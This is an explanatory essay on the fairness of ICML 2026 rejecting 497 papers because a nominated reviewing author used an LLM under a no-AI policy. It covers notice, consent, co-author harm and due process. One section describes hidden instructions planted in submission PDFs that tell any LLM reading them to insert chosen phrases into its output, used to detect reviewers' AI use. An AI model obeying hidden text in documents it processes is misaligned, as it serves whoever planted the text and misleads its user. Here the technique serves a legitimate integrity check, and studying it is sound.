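# Fairness of ICML 2026 rejecting whole papers for one reviewing author's AI use

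## What did ICML do in March 2026, and who was affected?

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly research conference, among the most prestigious in its field. On 18 March 2026 its organisers announced that they had rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of those submitted for that summer's meeting in Seoul. They rejected each paper because one of its authors, chosen by the group to review other people's submissions, had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after agreeing to review without one. The content of the papers played no part in the decision. Most machine-learning papers have several authors, so the rejections also affected people who had broken no rule.

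### How ICML reviews papers

In computer science, a conference paper is usually the finished publication. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that conferences such as ICML review whole papers, and that researchers often rate these conferences as highly as journals or higher. Their paper is an inside account of the 2026 reviewing, since its co-authors include all four program chairs, who ran the process and had the final say on which papers were accepted.

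Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled in three years, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The 2026 conference had 17,886 reviewers, who read their assigned papers, wrote evaluations with scores, and recommended acceptance or rejection. It also had 1,728 area chairs, senior researchers who each oversaw the reviews of a batch of papers and made a recommendation on each one. Those recommendations went to 251 senior area chairs and then to the program chairs. The process is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. Authors can reply to the reviews before a decision is made. ICML accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6 per cent.

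Reviewing takes a great deal of unpaid labour, so ICML recruits reviewers from among the people who want their own papers reviewed. It aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and granted no reduced loads. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors receive a service from their peers and should give something back. For each submission, the authors had to nominate one qualified person among them as its reciprocal reviewer. Qualifying required the research experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author.

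The details of this system determined who lost a paper in March. ICML's call for papers introduced a rule for 2026 that one person could be the reciprocal reviewer for at most two submissions. A paper did not need a reciprocal reviewer if none of its authors qualified, or if every qualified author already had two nominations or held a more senior role at the conference. Separately, anyone with four or more submissions had to review, nominated or not. The program chairs also recruited reviewers directly, and area chairs added more as gaps appeared. So a person could review for ICML, and even be an author there, without being the reciprocal reviewer for any paper.

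In a desk rejection, the organisers reject a paper for a rule violation without judging its merit. This normally happens early and for formal reasons, such as breaking anonymity or submitting the same work to two conferences at once. The March 2026 rejections came later than usual, when some of the papers already had a full set of reviews.

### Two rules for two kinds of reviewer

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For 2026, the program chairs replaced the ban with two policies because their surveys of past reviewers had found the community split.

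Policy A, the conservative one, forbade reviewers from using LLMs at any stage of reviewing, except inadvertently through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B, the more permissive one, let reviewers give the submission to an LLM if the service did not train on the data and limited how long it kept the data. They could then use the LLM to ask about an unfamiliar concept, look for related work, and polish the wording of the finished review. Reviewers still had to judge the paper themselves. They could not ask the LLM for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline, questions for the authors, or the review itself.

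If two reviewers each pasted the same paper into a chatbot to ask what a term meant, this was therefore allowed for a reviewer under Policy B but a breach of academic integrity for one under Policy A.

Authors and reviewers both had a say in which policy applied. Authors could require Policy A for their paper or allow either policy, and according to Kim and colleagues they required A for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4 per cent). Of the 16,824 main-track reviewers whom ICML asked before reviewing began, 2,726 preferred A, 5,711 preferred B, and 8,387, almost half, would accept either. ICML then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Some of these assignments were random because the program chairs were also running an experiment on the effects of the two policies. Area chairs invited a further 486 reviewers after reviewing had started, and those reviewers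 had to follow Policy A.

### From the policy to the rejections

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) presented the two policies on 10 December 2025. Two days later ICML added links to the policy in its call for papers. The submission site opened on 8 January 2026.

Authors had to register an abstract by 23 January and upload the full paper by 28 January. They named their reciprocal reviewer on the abstract form, and after the abstract deadline the program chairs would approve adding or removing an author only in exceptional circumstances. That deadline matters more for the co-authors because, by the time anyone wrote a review, they could no longer easily leave a paper or remove one another from it.

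ICML scheduled the following two weeks for matching reviewers to papers, and 12 February to 12 March for writing reviews. During those four weeks, the submission PDFs contained text, hidden from human readers, instructing LLMs to include certain phrases in their reviews. If these phrases appeared in a review by someone under Policy A, and a person had checked the case, the organisers counted the review as a violation.

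On 18 March, six days after the reviews were due and six days before authors were to start answering them, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced three measures they had taken, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They had deleted every flagged review. If more than half of a person's reviews were flagged, they had deleted all of that person's reviews and removed the person from the reviewer pool. They had also rejected each submission whose reciprocal reviewer had written a flagged review. They said they had found only that a reviewer had used an LLM at some point after agreeing not to, and were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intent.

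Eight days later, on 26 March, Agarwal and colleagues corrected a number in their post. It had originally attributed the 497 rejected papers to "506 reciprocal reviewers", but 506 was the count of everyone with a flagged review. Only 398 of those people were the reciprocal reviewer of a submission still under consideration. In the same update, they also added an estimate of the risk of false accusations and thanked the reviewers who had written in to accept responsibility.

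The correction changed no paper's outcome, but it matters for the argument about fairness. According to the first version, everyone ICML caught had lost a paper, while the corrected version shows that about one in five had not.

### How the numbers fit together

These are the counts as they stand in the corrected announcement by Agarwal and colleagues:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 795 | Flagged reviews, about 1% of all reviews |
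| 506 | Flagged reviewers, the people who wrote those reviews |
| 398 | Flagged reviewers who were the reciprocal reviewer of an active submission |
| 108 | Flagged reviewers who were not |
| 497 | Rejected submissions, about 2% of all submissions |
| 51 | Flagged reviewers whom ICML removed from the pool, with all their reviews |

The 1 per cent is a share of all reviews at the conference, including those under Policy B, where ICML took no action on this evidence. The share among Policy A reviews must have been higher, but ICML did not report it in the announcement.

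The 506 flagged reviewers had 795 flagged reviews between them, an average of about 1.6 each. Each person had at least one, which leaves 289 additional reviews, so at least 217 people had exactly one. With a normal load of five or six papers, the typical flagged reviewer had left detectable traces of an LLM in less than a third of their reviews. The 51 reviewers ICML removed, about a tenth of the total, were exceptions.

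However, one flagged review was enough for ICML to reject a paper. The 455 flagged reviewers who fell short of the halfway mark for removal stayed in the reviewer pool, and their remaining reviews still counted, even where ICML had rejected their own submissions. Conversely, a reviewer with flags on most of their reviews would lose no paper under this rule if they were not the nominated reviewer for any active submission.

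ICML rejected 497 submissions linked to 398 reciprocal reviewers, an average of about 1.25 per reviewer. If each paper had a single reciprocal reviewer and ICML enforced its cap of two nominations per reviewer, 299 reviewers were each linked to one rejected paper and 99 were each linked to two. This split is calculated from the published totals, and ICML did not report it.

### The rule that ICML applied

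ICML rejected a submission if its reciprocal reviewer wrote at least one flagged review. Suppose Ana and Ben write a paper and nominate Ana as its reciprocal reviewer. Ben also has a paper with Chen, for which Ben is the reciprocal reviewer. If ICML flags one of Ben's reviews, it rejects his paper with Chen but not his paper with Ana. His paper with Ana is rejected if ICML flags one of her reviews, no matter how carefully Ben did his own reviewing.

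ICML rejected the papers over AI use in reviewing, but many accounts describe the case wrongly. The most common mistake is to say that the papers themselves were the product of AI. Semafor, a news outlet, opened its report by writing that the conference had rejected hundreds of papers "after revealing that the authors used AI". The next sentences explain that the AI use was in reviewing, but a reader who stops at the first will misunderstand the offence. ICML's call for papers expressly allowed authors to use LLMs in their research and writing, so long as they took responsibility for the result. Semafor also reported that about 2 per cent of authors were caught, but that figure refers to papers. The 398 reciprocal reviewers who were caught make up about half of one per cent of the 76,159 people who submitted work to ICML.

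A flagged reviewer did not necessarily lose every paper with their name on it, though several accounts could easily be read that way. *Nature*'s report, in the excerpt republished by Library Learning Space (2026), said that authors whose reviews broke the policy "had their papers rejected". Mao, in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, wrote that the papers of reviewers who violated the policy would be rejected, as one of the 16 in his batch was. Even Kim and colleagues, who include the program chairs, refer loosely to submissions "by reviewers" who broke the rule.

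The confusion is understandable, because ICML had threatened a broader penalty than it imposed. When submissions opened, the program chairs warned that if a reviewer failed in their duties, all of that person's papers might be rejected. In March they limited the penalty to papers for which the person was the nominee. A senior researcher with ten submissions and one flagged review could therefore lose at most two through their own conduct, far fewer than the popular version of the rule suggests. Two papers by the same flagged author could have different outcomes, depending on whether that author was the nominee for each.

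The uncorrected count has also persisted. *AI's Latest Casualty* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that about 500 submissions were rejected because roughly the same number of reciprocal reviewers had broken Policy A. That was a fair reading of the 18 March post, but it overstates the number of reviewers by about a hundred.

### How many submissions were there?

Accounts of the affair disagree about the total from which the 497 came. The best figure is 24,661. It appears in ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which the conference issued when it opened in July, and Kim and colleagues give the same total with a breakdown: 23,918 papers in the main track, for original research, and 743 in a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. (The fact sheet labels the whole 24,661 as the main track. The breakdown shows that this is a slip.)

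Sources that give 23,918 are therefore counting only the main track. Another common figure, 24,371, comes from ICML's post on X on 29 January, as the deadline passed. Kamath, Gorman and Emerson (2026) explain in *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To* that they posted submission numbers only on social media and kept the blog for significant announcements, which may be why an early count spread so widely. Some accounts give a figure as high as 33,000, which matches neither the fact sheet nor the study. The share of papers rejected is between 2.0 and 2.1 per cent on any of ICML's own three figures.

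### The people behind the papers

ICML did not publish how many co-authors lost a paper, but the conference-wide totals allow a rough estimate. There were 76,159 authors and 24,661 submissions, or about 3.1 different authors per paper. At that rate, the 497 rejected papers would have listed about 1,500 names. Subtracting one nominee per paper leaves about 1,000 co-author names.

This estimate is probably too low. The total of 76,159 counts each person once, however many papers they submitted, so the average paper must have had more than 3.1 authors. On the other hand, the estimate will count some co-authors twice because they were on two of the rejected papers, and it may include a few who were themselves flagged reviewers. It also assumes that the rejected papers resembled the rest of the conference, and ICML has released nothing that could be used to test this. Some of the 497 papers may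 have had a single author, so rejecting them affected no co-authors. Still, it is reasonable to assume that a thousand or more co-authors had no flagged review of their own, which would mean they outnumbered the 398 reciprocal reviewers by at least five to two.

The measures also affected authors whose only connection to a flagged reviewer was that one had reviewed their paper. The organisers deleted 795 reviews for containing the telltale phrases. They also deleted the unflagged reviews of the 51 people they removed, perhaps a hundred more if those people had the usual load. Each deletion left a paper with one fewer review. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that area chairs might have to find new reviewers less than a week before authors were due to begin their replies. They also expected some of the reviewers whose papers they had just rejected to stop responding.

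## Had the authors been told of the rule, and had they agreed to it?

ICML had warned in writing, weeks before the submission deadline, that a reviewer who broke the LLM policy could have papers rejected. It threatened a larger penalty than it imposed in March. The authors therefore had notice, but whether they had agreed is harder to settle. ICML had asked its reviewers to affirm the penalty explicitly, while their co-authors had accepted it only as anyone who submits a paper accepts the conference's rules.

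### What the rules threatened

The fullest statement of the rule is in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a page of standards for authors, reviewers and chairs. ICML warned that if a reviewer or area chair who was also an author neglected their duties, "all of the submissions on which they are an author might be desk ...", whatever the papers' merit. Its examples of neglect were missing deadlines, failing to communicate in time, handing in low-quality reviews and violating the LLM policy. ICML added that this ground for rejection was "not limited to reciprocal reviewers".

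Four other texts carried versions of the same threat, for different readers:

| Where the threat appeared | Main readers | What could trigger it | What the reviewer could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML's Call for Papers | Authors | Failing to take part adequately, for example through late or "highly insufficient or inappropriate" reviews | Their own submissions, nominee or not |
| ICML's ethics page | Authors, reviewers, chairs | Neglect of duties, including LLM violations | All submissions on which they are an author |
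| ICML's LLM policy | Reviewers, and authors choosing a policy | Any attempt to deviate from the assigned policy | Their own submissions |
| The January blog post by Agarwal and colleagues | Authors | Failing in reviewing duties | All of their papers |
| ICML's review form | Reviewers | Any deviation from the assigned policy | Their own submissions |

An author who read only the Call for Papers would have learned that ICML could reject a reviewer's papers for bad reviewing and that it had a new LLM policy, but not that breaking the policy counted as bad reviewing. To learn that, they had to follow a link to the policy or to the ethics page. ICML had published the policy more than six weeks before the abstract deadline, so authors had time to read it.

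In their January post, Agarwal and colleagues gave the plainest warning anywhere in the rules that innocent people could suffer for the conduct of others. They told the leaders of research groups that if a paper with their name on it involved abuse of the peer-review system, ICML might reject everything they had submitted, whether or not they knew of the abuse. They called these "cascading desk rejections" and urged group leaders to work closely with all the contributing authors. But the warning concerned other offences: hidden prompts planted by authors, collusion, low-quality AI-generated papers, and splitting one piece of work into many submissions. Most of these leave traces in the paper, which a co-author can read. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with reviewing separately, in a single sentence that did not mention co-authors.

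The ethics page is uneven in the same way. ICML wrote that it could reject all of an author's submissions for prompt injection "regardless whether all authors knew about it", but did not say this about neglect of reviewing. The page still implied that co-authors could lose their papers over one author's reviewing, though ICML never said so explicitly. Reviewing is confidential, so co-authors almost never know how one of them does it, and the penalty would hardly ever apply if their ignorance spared a paper. It is therefore hard to read the omission as meaning that ignorance would count in co-authors' favour.

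### More than ICML carried out

When ICML flagged one of Ben's reviews in the earlier example, it rejected his paper with Chen but not the one with Ana. Any of the five texts would have allowed it to reject both, since none limits rejection to the nominee's papers. Agarwal and colleagues gave no reason for that limit when they announced the rejections. The computer scientist Ben Recht, in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), wrote that ICML had rejected every paper by anyone it caught. ICML did not do this, but his claim fairly describes what the rules permitted.

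The rules also left the outcome open, since each text used "may", "might" or "can" rather than "will". The LLM policy and the review form did make clear that any deviation counted, so reviewers could not claim they had been promised that a first offence would go unpunished. But they could not tell from the rules which of a reviewer's papers ICML would reject, or whether it would reject a paper over one review out of six or only if the reviewer had handed the whole job to a chatbot.

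Discretion of this kind usually suggests that someone will decide what penalty each case deserves. ICML instead chose one rule, milder than the maximum, and applied it to every nominee with a flagged review. That has the merit of treating like cases alike, but an author who had studied the rules in January could have known the worst that might happen, not the rule by which ICML would decide.

The rules allowed sanctions other than rejecting papers. ICML wrote that individuals found in violation "may face sanctions and/or have their submissions rejected", and that it would keep a list of their names, which it might share with other conferences, journals or organisations that asked. So the rules available to authors allowed ICML to penalise the reviewer alone, and a co-author could reasonably have expected it to start there.

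### Which papers had a nominee

The penalty applied to the paper for which a reciprocal reviewer had been nominated, so a paper without one could not be rejected under this rule. The exemptions from reviewing therefore also protected some papers from the penalty. Three students who had each published one paper could submit together without this risk, because none of them was qualified to review. The same was true of a paper written only by one of those students and an area chair.

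Everyone else had to nominate a reviewer who agreed to serve, and ICML could reject a submission without a nominee. Everyone with four submissions had to review, and the program chairs could extend this requirement to those with three if they ran short of reviewers. ICML told authors in its FAQ that it would not penalise them for nominating someone in good faith who turned out to be unqualified or was already an area chair.

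This matters for consent because authors could not accept the conference's other terms while declining this one. If a paper had a qualified and available author, its authors had to put someone forward as a reviewer, and under the March rule the paper could then be rejected because of that person's reviewing.

### What the reviewers had agreed to

The case for holding the reviewers to their word is strong, and it rests mainly on what they affirmed while reviewing rather than on the policy they picked when they signed up. ICML displayed each reviewer's assigned policy on the page where they managed their reviews. The form for every review then asked them to affirm that they had "strictly followed" that policy and understood that any deviation could lead to the rejection of their own submissions. A reviewer with five or six papers saw this statement once for each. A reviewer who affirmed it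 on a review that a chatbot had helped to write either made a false statement or had not understood which policy applied to them.

Reviewers could also ask for Policy B when they signed up. ICML reserved the right to override that request if it needed more Policy A reviewers, and promised only to keep such overrides to a minimum. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen "Policy A" or "I am okay with either [Policy] A or B", and to nobody who strongly preferred B.

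The case that reviewers agreed is weaker for those who ticked "okay with either", because expressing indifference is not the same as promising to do without an LLM for a month. Recht, in Theory of Computing Report, described them as people who "didn't care" and whom ICML then told of their policy in one of many "absurdly long emails". Some of them plausibly never noticed which policy they had been given. Many of the flagged reviewers may have been in this group, since about three times as many people ticked "either" as ticked A, but ICML has not published how many of the 506 gave each answer.

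Still, the objection is weaker than it seems. A reviewer who says they are okay with A or B has accepted A and left the choice to the conference. Even if ticking that option was not yet a promise, the affirmation on the review form was. The objection does show that some reviewers were more to blame than others, though ICML gave them the same penalty. A reviewer who demanded a ban on LLMs and then used one is a hypocrite, while one who did not mind either way and lost track of the assignment was careless.

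A further complication, which ICML's reply does not address, is that some reviewers could not hold out for Policy B. Under what ICML called the reciprocity requirement, any reviewer who was also an author of a paper requiring Policy A had to be willing to follow Policy A. Suppose Ben would much rather review with an LLM, but Chen insists that their own paper go only to reviewers who don't use one. Ben then has to tick A or "either", and will appear in ICML's records as having no strong preference for B. The number of flagged reviewers in that position is unknown. They would have little to complain about, though, because their own paper had the protection they failed to give others.

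The reply also doesn't fit the reviewers whom area chairs invited after reviewing had begun. They could accept Policy A or decline the invitation. Those who accepted consented in the ordinary sense, but they did not have the choice between two policies that the March announcement describes.

### What the surveys can support

ICML had also consulted past reviewers before it wrote the policy. In November 2025, Agarwal and colleagues ran two anonymous surveys of randomly selected ICML 2025 reviewers, many of whom were also authors, and they reported the results in December.

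The first survey went to 1,100 people and got 150 replies. It offered a choice between a permissive policy and a conservative one that still allowed limited LLM use, as long as the reviewer did not feed in the submission. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option, so the organisers sent a second survey to 500 different people, with a complete ban as the conservative policy, and got 74 replies. As reviewers, about 40 per cent of these respondents strongly preferred the ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, roughly half preferred to require the ban for their papers and half preferred to allow LLMs.

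Recht made fun of a conference for setting policy by a survey of this size, and the sample is indeed small. With 74 replies, a figure of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to account for the ban's lead. That margin assumes the 15 per cent who replied resembled the 85 per cent who did not, and the choices people made a few months later suggest they did not. When ICML asked its 2026 reviewers, only 16 per cent preferred Policy A, while half would take either policy. Authors required Policy A for 29 per cent of papers, not 50. People with strong feelings against LLMs were probably more likely to answer the survey. The later figures are better evidence than the survey for Agarwal and colleagues' broad conclusion that a single rule would alienate a large part of the community.

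The organisers also asked how people who preferred the permissive policy would behave if told to follow the conservative one. They warned readers to take the answers "with a giant grain of salt", since the question was hypothetical and respondents might want to look virtuous. They inferred that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", and hoped for better in practice because most Policy A reviewers would have chosen that policy. So the program chairs expected some breaches when they introduced the rule, and said so publicly six weeks before authors had to register their papers. Anyone who read that post together with the ethics page could have worked out that some papers were likely to be at risk.

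Agarwal and colleagues wrote that respondents "universally" viewed the reciprocal requirement as fair. The respondents, presumably the 74 in the second survey, endorsed the principle that people who want their own papers reviewed without LLMs should be willing to review without them. That survey is the only one that the organisers describe as reminding people of the requirement. The principle concerns who must follow Policy A, not what should happen to somebody who breaks it, let alone to that person's co-authors. The post describes no question about penalties, so the finding does not show that respondents would have considered the 497 rejections fair.

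### What the co-authors had agreed to

Nobody can submit to ICML without accepting its rules, and in that sense all the co-authors had agreed. They did so mostly through the submitting author, whom ICML made responsible for ensuring that the others had approved the final manuscript and agreed to its submission. The Author Instructions told authors that they would be asked to confirm that their submission complied with the code of conduct, and referred them to the Call for Papers for further policies. The threat to reject a negligent reviewer's papers was on the ethics page, which is separate from the code of conduct, a document ICML describes as covering professional conduct. Neither the Author Instructions nor the Call for Papers describes a step at which each co-author accepted that threat, whereas reviewers had to accept it on every review form.

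Some authors were less likely than others to see the January warning, which appeared on a blog that ICML had started only that year. Kamath and colleagues, who ran the conference's communications, publicised each major post on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn. They later acknowledged that the lack of coverage on platforms outside the English-speaking world was "a notable omission". They also could not use ICML's Facebook account, which has 18,000 followers, because nobody knew who held the password. These gaps matter less because authors who missed the blog could still have had notice from the Call for Papers, where they had to look for the deadlines and the page limit.

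Suppose Chen read every page of ICML's rules before agreeing to submit with Ben. Chen would have known that ICML might reject their paper along with Ben's others if he neglected his reviewing, and that breaking the LLM policy counted as neglect. But when they submitted, Chen could not have known whether the ban would apply to Ben, because ICML matched reviewers with papers after the deadline and assigned some of the policies at random. It then told each reviewer their own policy but kept it from authors, other reviewers and area chairs, so Chen could have found out only by asking Ben. Chen would have known from the start that Ben had to be prepared to follow Policy A only if their own paper required it.

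So the co-authors' consent to this particular risk was weak. They had agreed to a general power of the conference, in many cases through someone else, and before the facts that would determine the risk existed.

### How much notice and consent can justify

The defence of ICML from notice and consent is that it published the penalty and people chose to submit, so they cannot now object that ICML applied it. ICML did publish the penalty. Nobody had seen the nominee-only rule before March, but authors who had notice that all of a person's papers were at risk are in a poor position to protest that ICML rejected fewer. The complaint that the penalty came without warning therefore fails, for co-authors as well as reviewers.

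It is less clear that submitting a paper meant agreeing to the rule. An author who disliked the rule could accept a delay and submit the paper elsewhere, but only if the other authors went along. A junior author on a team of six had no such power, and could only stay on the paper or give up credit for the work. People often accept terms under that sort of pressure, and we usually hold them to those terms. We are less inclined to do so when a term makes them answer for someone else, and their accepting the term does not settle whether it is fair to make them do that.

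Notice is useful mainly because it lets people avoid the penalty, so it also helps some people more than others. Ben could avoid the penalty by writing his reviews himself, and he had until he submitted the last one to do so. Chen's best chance to act had passed by the end of January, when ICML was just starting to match reviewers with papers.

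## How was a violation established, and could the authors contest it?

ICML had very strong evidence that the reviewers it flagged had used an LLM. It checked their reviews for random phrases it had hidden in the papers they reviewed, rather than using software that guesses from a text's style whether an AI wrote it. What ICML did after finding a match is harder to defend, because no public document shows that it heard from the reviewers or their co-authors before rejecting their papers, or that it offered them an appeal.

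### How the check worked

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two of them at random for each paper. The hidden instruction in the paper's PDF told any LLM that processed the file to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases. Agarwal and colleagues had tested this on leading LLMs shortly before the submission deadline, and it worked over 80 per cent of the time for most of them.

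A person then inspected every match, because a reviewer could also write the phrases without using an LLM, for example by quoting the hidden text in a complaint about it. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, planted similar instructions later in 2026. The computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper he was reviewing for NeurIPS because he thought its authors had put them there, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). ICML's inspectors looked for reviews that merely mentioned the hidden text, but Agarwal and colleagues did not report how many matches the inspectors dismissed for that reason.

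### The risk of a false accusation

Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of drawing any given pair of phrases at less than one in ten billion. With 170,000 phrases, there are about 28.9 billion ordered pairs (170,000 × 169,999). Order doesn't matter, so there are half as many distinct pairs, about 14.45 billion.

This is not the chance of accusing an innocent reviewer, because an ordinary review may contain several phrases from the dictionary by accident. Each of ICML's tens of thousands of reviews was also another opportunity for a mistake. The family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive in a whole set of tests, is more useful. In their update of 26 March, Agarwal and colleagues gave it as 0.0001 across all reviews under Policy A.

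The 1-in-10,000 false-flag rate applies to the whole conference, not to each review. If every Policy A reviewer obeyed the rule, coincidence would be expected to produce a false flag in about one of every 10,000 such conferences. A rate of one false accusation in every 10,000 reviews would mean that ICML had probably wronged several people.

The method for keeping this rate low comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its main idea is to make the error rate depend on the organisers' random draw rather than on how people write. Software that looks for an LLM's typical style will repeatedly misjudge people who naturally write that way. A random draw avoids this. Suppose Ben writes a review unaided, and it happens to contain 3 phrases from a list of 1,000. The organisers drew a phrase for that paper without any knowledge of his review, so the chance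 that they drew one of his three is 3 in 1,000, whichever three they are.

To get from one review to a whole conference, Rao and colleagues add up these chances. If N is the number of times that any candidate phrase appears in any honest review, and W is the number of candidates, then

family-wise error rate ≤ N / W

Adding the chances can overstate the risk but never understate it, so the limit holds even if several reviews share a draw, as reviews of the same paper did at ICML. The organisers can also count N before they look up which phrases they drew. If the total is too high, they set aside the reviews and phrases that contribute most to it, which means they will miss some LLM use.

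ICML has not published its calculation, but the formula suggests that its rate of 0.0001 would correspond to about 1.4 million accidental pairs out of 14.45 billion candidates. A review with ten dictionary phrases would contain 45 pairs, so reaching that total would take about 32,000 such reviews.

Rao and colleagues also tested the method on real reviews of papers that had no hidden instructions. They used 10,022 reviews from the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), before ChatGPT existed, and 28,028 from the 2024 meeting. In one test, they drew a citation for each paper from a list of 109,989 invented ones, each combining a common surname with a year. Between 2 and 3 per cent of the reviews contained some citation on the list, but none contained the one drawn for its paper.

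Another test used a list of 1,000 rare technical terms. Nearly every review contained at least one, and the term drawn for the paper appeared by chance in 0.4 per cent of reviews, or about 40 of those from 2021. When Rao and colleagues controlled the family-wise error rate, the false flags disappeared, but so did nearly all the correct ones. With a short list, organisers must either accept some false accusations or miss nearly all violations. ICML avoided that choice by drawing two phrases from a very long list.

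The 0.0001 figure covers only coincidental matches. To reject a paper over a match, ICML also had to know that the reviewer was under Policy A and was the paper's nominee. It took both facts from its own records, and the nominees had sometimes changed. Authors could use a correction form to replace a nominee, but ICML told them the original name would still appear on the submission. The organisers also confused flagged reviewers with nominees in the first version of their announcement. There is no sign that ICML rejected any paper because of a clerical error, but the statistics would not have revealed one.

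### What a match shows

A match shows that an LLM processed the PDF and that some of the LLM's output ended up in the review, which is enough to establish a breach of Policy A. The policy makes an exception for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers, but such use is unlikely to explain a match. A grammar checker that receives only the reviewer's own sentences, for example, never receives the hidden instruction.

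A match does not show how much of the review came from the LLM. A reviewer might read a paper carefully, write a review, and then give a chatbot both the paper and the draft to improve the English. That review could contain the same two phrases as one from a reviewer who never opened the paper, even though Policy B would have allowed what the careful reviewer did.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the LLM's role in the flagged reviews inconsistently. When they explain which reviews they deleted, they call them "LLM generated". Elsewhere they claim only that an LLM played some part in the writing, which is the most their method can establish. They also suggest that the method may catch only the most careless uses, in which the reviewer pastes the output straight into the review. If so, many of the 795 flagged reviews were probably written mostly by an LLM, but this guess about the group doesn't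 establish what any particular reviewer did.

A match also does not show the reviewer's intentions, and the number of flags is a poor guide to them. A reviewer who believed they were under Policy B might have used an LLM for every paper, while one who knowingly broke the rule when short of time might have done so only once. Removing reviewers with flags on more than half of their reviews is a sensible way to protect the remaining papers, but it does not distinguish people who knowingly broke the rule from those who misunderstood which policy applied to them.

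A match does not show who used the LLM. ICML encouraged first-time reviewers to find a mentor who would oversee and assist them, so a second person may have worked on some of the reviews. The reviewer would still be responsible for the review, having affirmed that it complied with the policy. A flagged review could also still be accurate and useful.

### Is it unfair that others escaped?

Many other breaches went undetected. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that 22.5 per cent of the Policy A respondents to an anonymous survey of reviewers said they had used an LLM anyway. The reviewers ICML caught therefore lost papers for something many of their colleagues did without consequence.

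The reviewers themselves have only a weak complaint that others were not caught, just as a driver fined for speeding cannot escape the fine by pointing to other speeders. Selective enforcement is more serious when the authorities choose whom to pursue or use a method that disproportionately catches a particular group. ICML did neither, because it put hidden instructions in every submission, and a reviewer's style or command of English did not affect which phrases it drew.

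However, the check selected for carelessness. A reviewer who had an AI write the whole review and then concealed it was less likely to be among the 506 than one who pasted in an AI-written paragraph without reading it. ICML can therefore say at most that everyone it penalised had broken the rule, not that it rejected papers only for the worst violations.

Chen lost a paper because Ben, a co-author, broke the rule carelessly, while another group kept theirs because their nominated reviewer broke it more carefully. A driver who complains that other speeders were not caught is usually told that he was still speeding. That answer does not work for Chen, who did not break the rule. From Chen's point of view, the difference between the two groups is pure luck.

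### What ICML told the authors

Institutions that punish people are usually expected to tell them the charge, show them the evidence, hear their side before imposing a penalty, have someone impartial decide, give reasons, and allow an appeal. Conference volunteers aren't expected to hold a trial for each paper, but each of these protections is meant to prevent a particular kind of mistake, so it makes sense to ask which ones the authors had.

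Authors were told of the charge, though apparently at the same time as the penalty. In the rejection notice, which recipients quoted on Reddit, ICML identified the paper's nominated reviewer by their account on OpenReview, the website used for reviewing. It wrote that this person had been required to follow Policy A, that it had found "strong evidence" of LLM use in at least one of their reviews, and that this breach of peer-review ethics was grounds for rejection.

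That gave the authors a clear reason for the finding but less of one for the penalty, because ICML's power to reject a paper does not explain why it chose to do so instead of penalising only the reviewer. Chen also learned from the notice that Ben was to blame. Ben would have had to explain himself to his collaborators without having had a chance, as far as the public record shows, to respond to ICML.

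The published part of the notice does not identify the review or the phrases, though ICML may have given more detail in the rest. ICML described the method in general terms in its announcement, so a flagged reviewer who had kept the PDFs and the text of their reviews could have partly checked the charge.

A co-author could not have done so, because the evidence was in a confidential review of somebody else's paper, and ICML forbids reviewers from discussing or sharing submissions without the program chairs' approval. If Ben denied using an LLM, Chen had no proper way to find out whether that was true.

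### Who decided, and whom they heard

Under its rules, ICML assigns suspected misconduct to the program chairs, the integrity chair or the Oversight Committee. It has not said which investigated these cases. The four program chairs, scientific integrity chair Nihar Shah and the communications chairs signed the announcement, which does not mention the Oversight Committee. The people who made the policy therefore also seem to have run the check, chosen the penalty and imposed it.

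Shah is also one of the four researchers who devised the detection method, and told The Transmitter that he had led its use at ICML. He therefore had a professional interest in its success. There is no evidence that this led to unfair treatment, and applying a fixed rule to a list of matches gives little opportunity for favouritism. The weakness is that no outsider is known to have examined the matches or the penalty before ICML acted.

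ICML does require a program chair with close personal ties to a paper's authors to leave the decision on that paper to the other chairs. It has not reported whether any chair had to step aside in any of the 497 cases. The area chairs could have provided a second opinion, but that was hard because ICML did not tell them which policy applied. Mao, an area chair, found this confusing.

In their announcement, the organisers describe a match, an inspection and a rejection, but do not mention asking flagged reviewers for an explanation before rejecting their papers. They were short of time, with only twelve days between the deadline for reviews and the start of the authors' replies.

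But ICML did not have to make its final decisions until 30 April. It could have told the affected authors in March that their papers faced rejection, let the reviewing continue, and ruled on any replies in April. This would have meant more work for reviewers and area chairs on up to 497 papers, most of which ICML would probably have rejected anyway. Keeping the method secret was not a reason to avoid asking authors for replies, because by Agarwal and colleagues' own account, people had known about the hidden text for almost the entire reviewing period.

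### Could anyone appeal?

ICML's announcement, ethics page and FAQ do not describe a way to contest the rejections, and ICML warned in the FAQ that it might be unable to answer enquiries because it received so many. There is also no public report that it withdrew a flag or reinstated a paper. The number of rejected papers was still 497 after the correction of 26 March, and The Transmitter reported it as just under 500 shortly before the conference opened.

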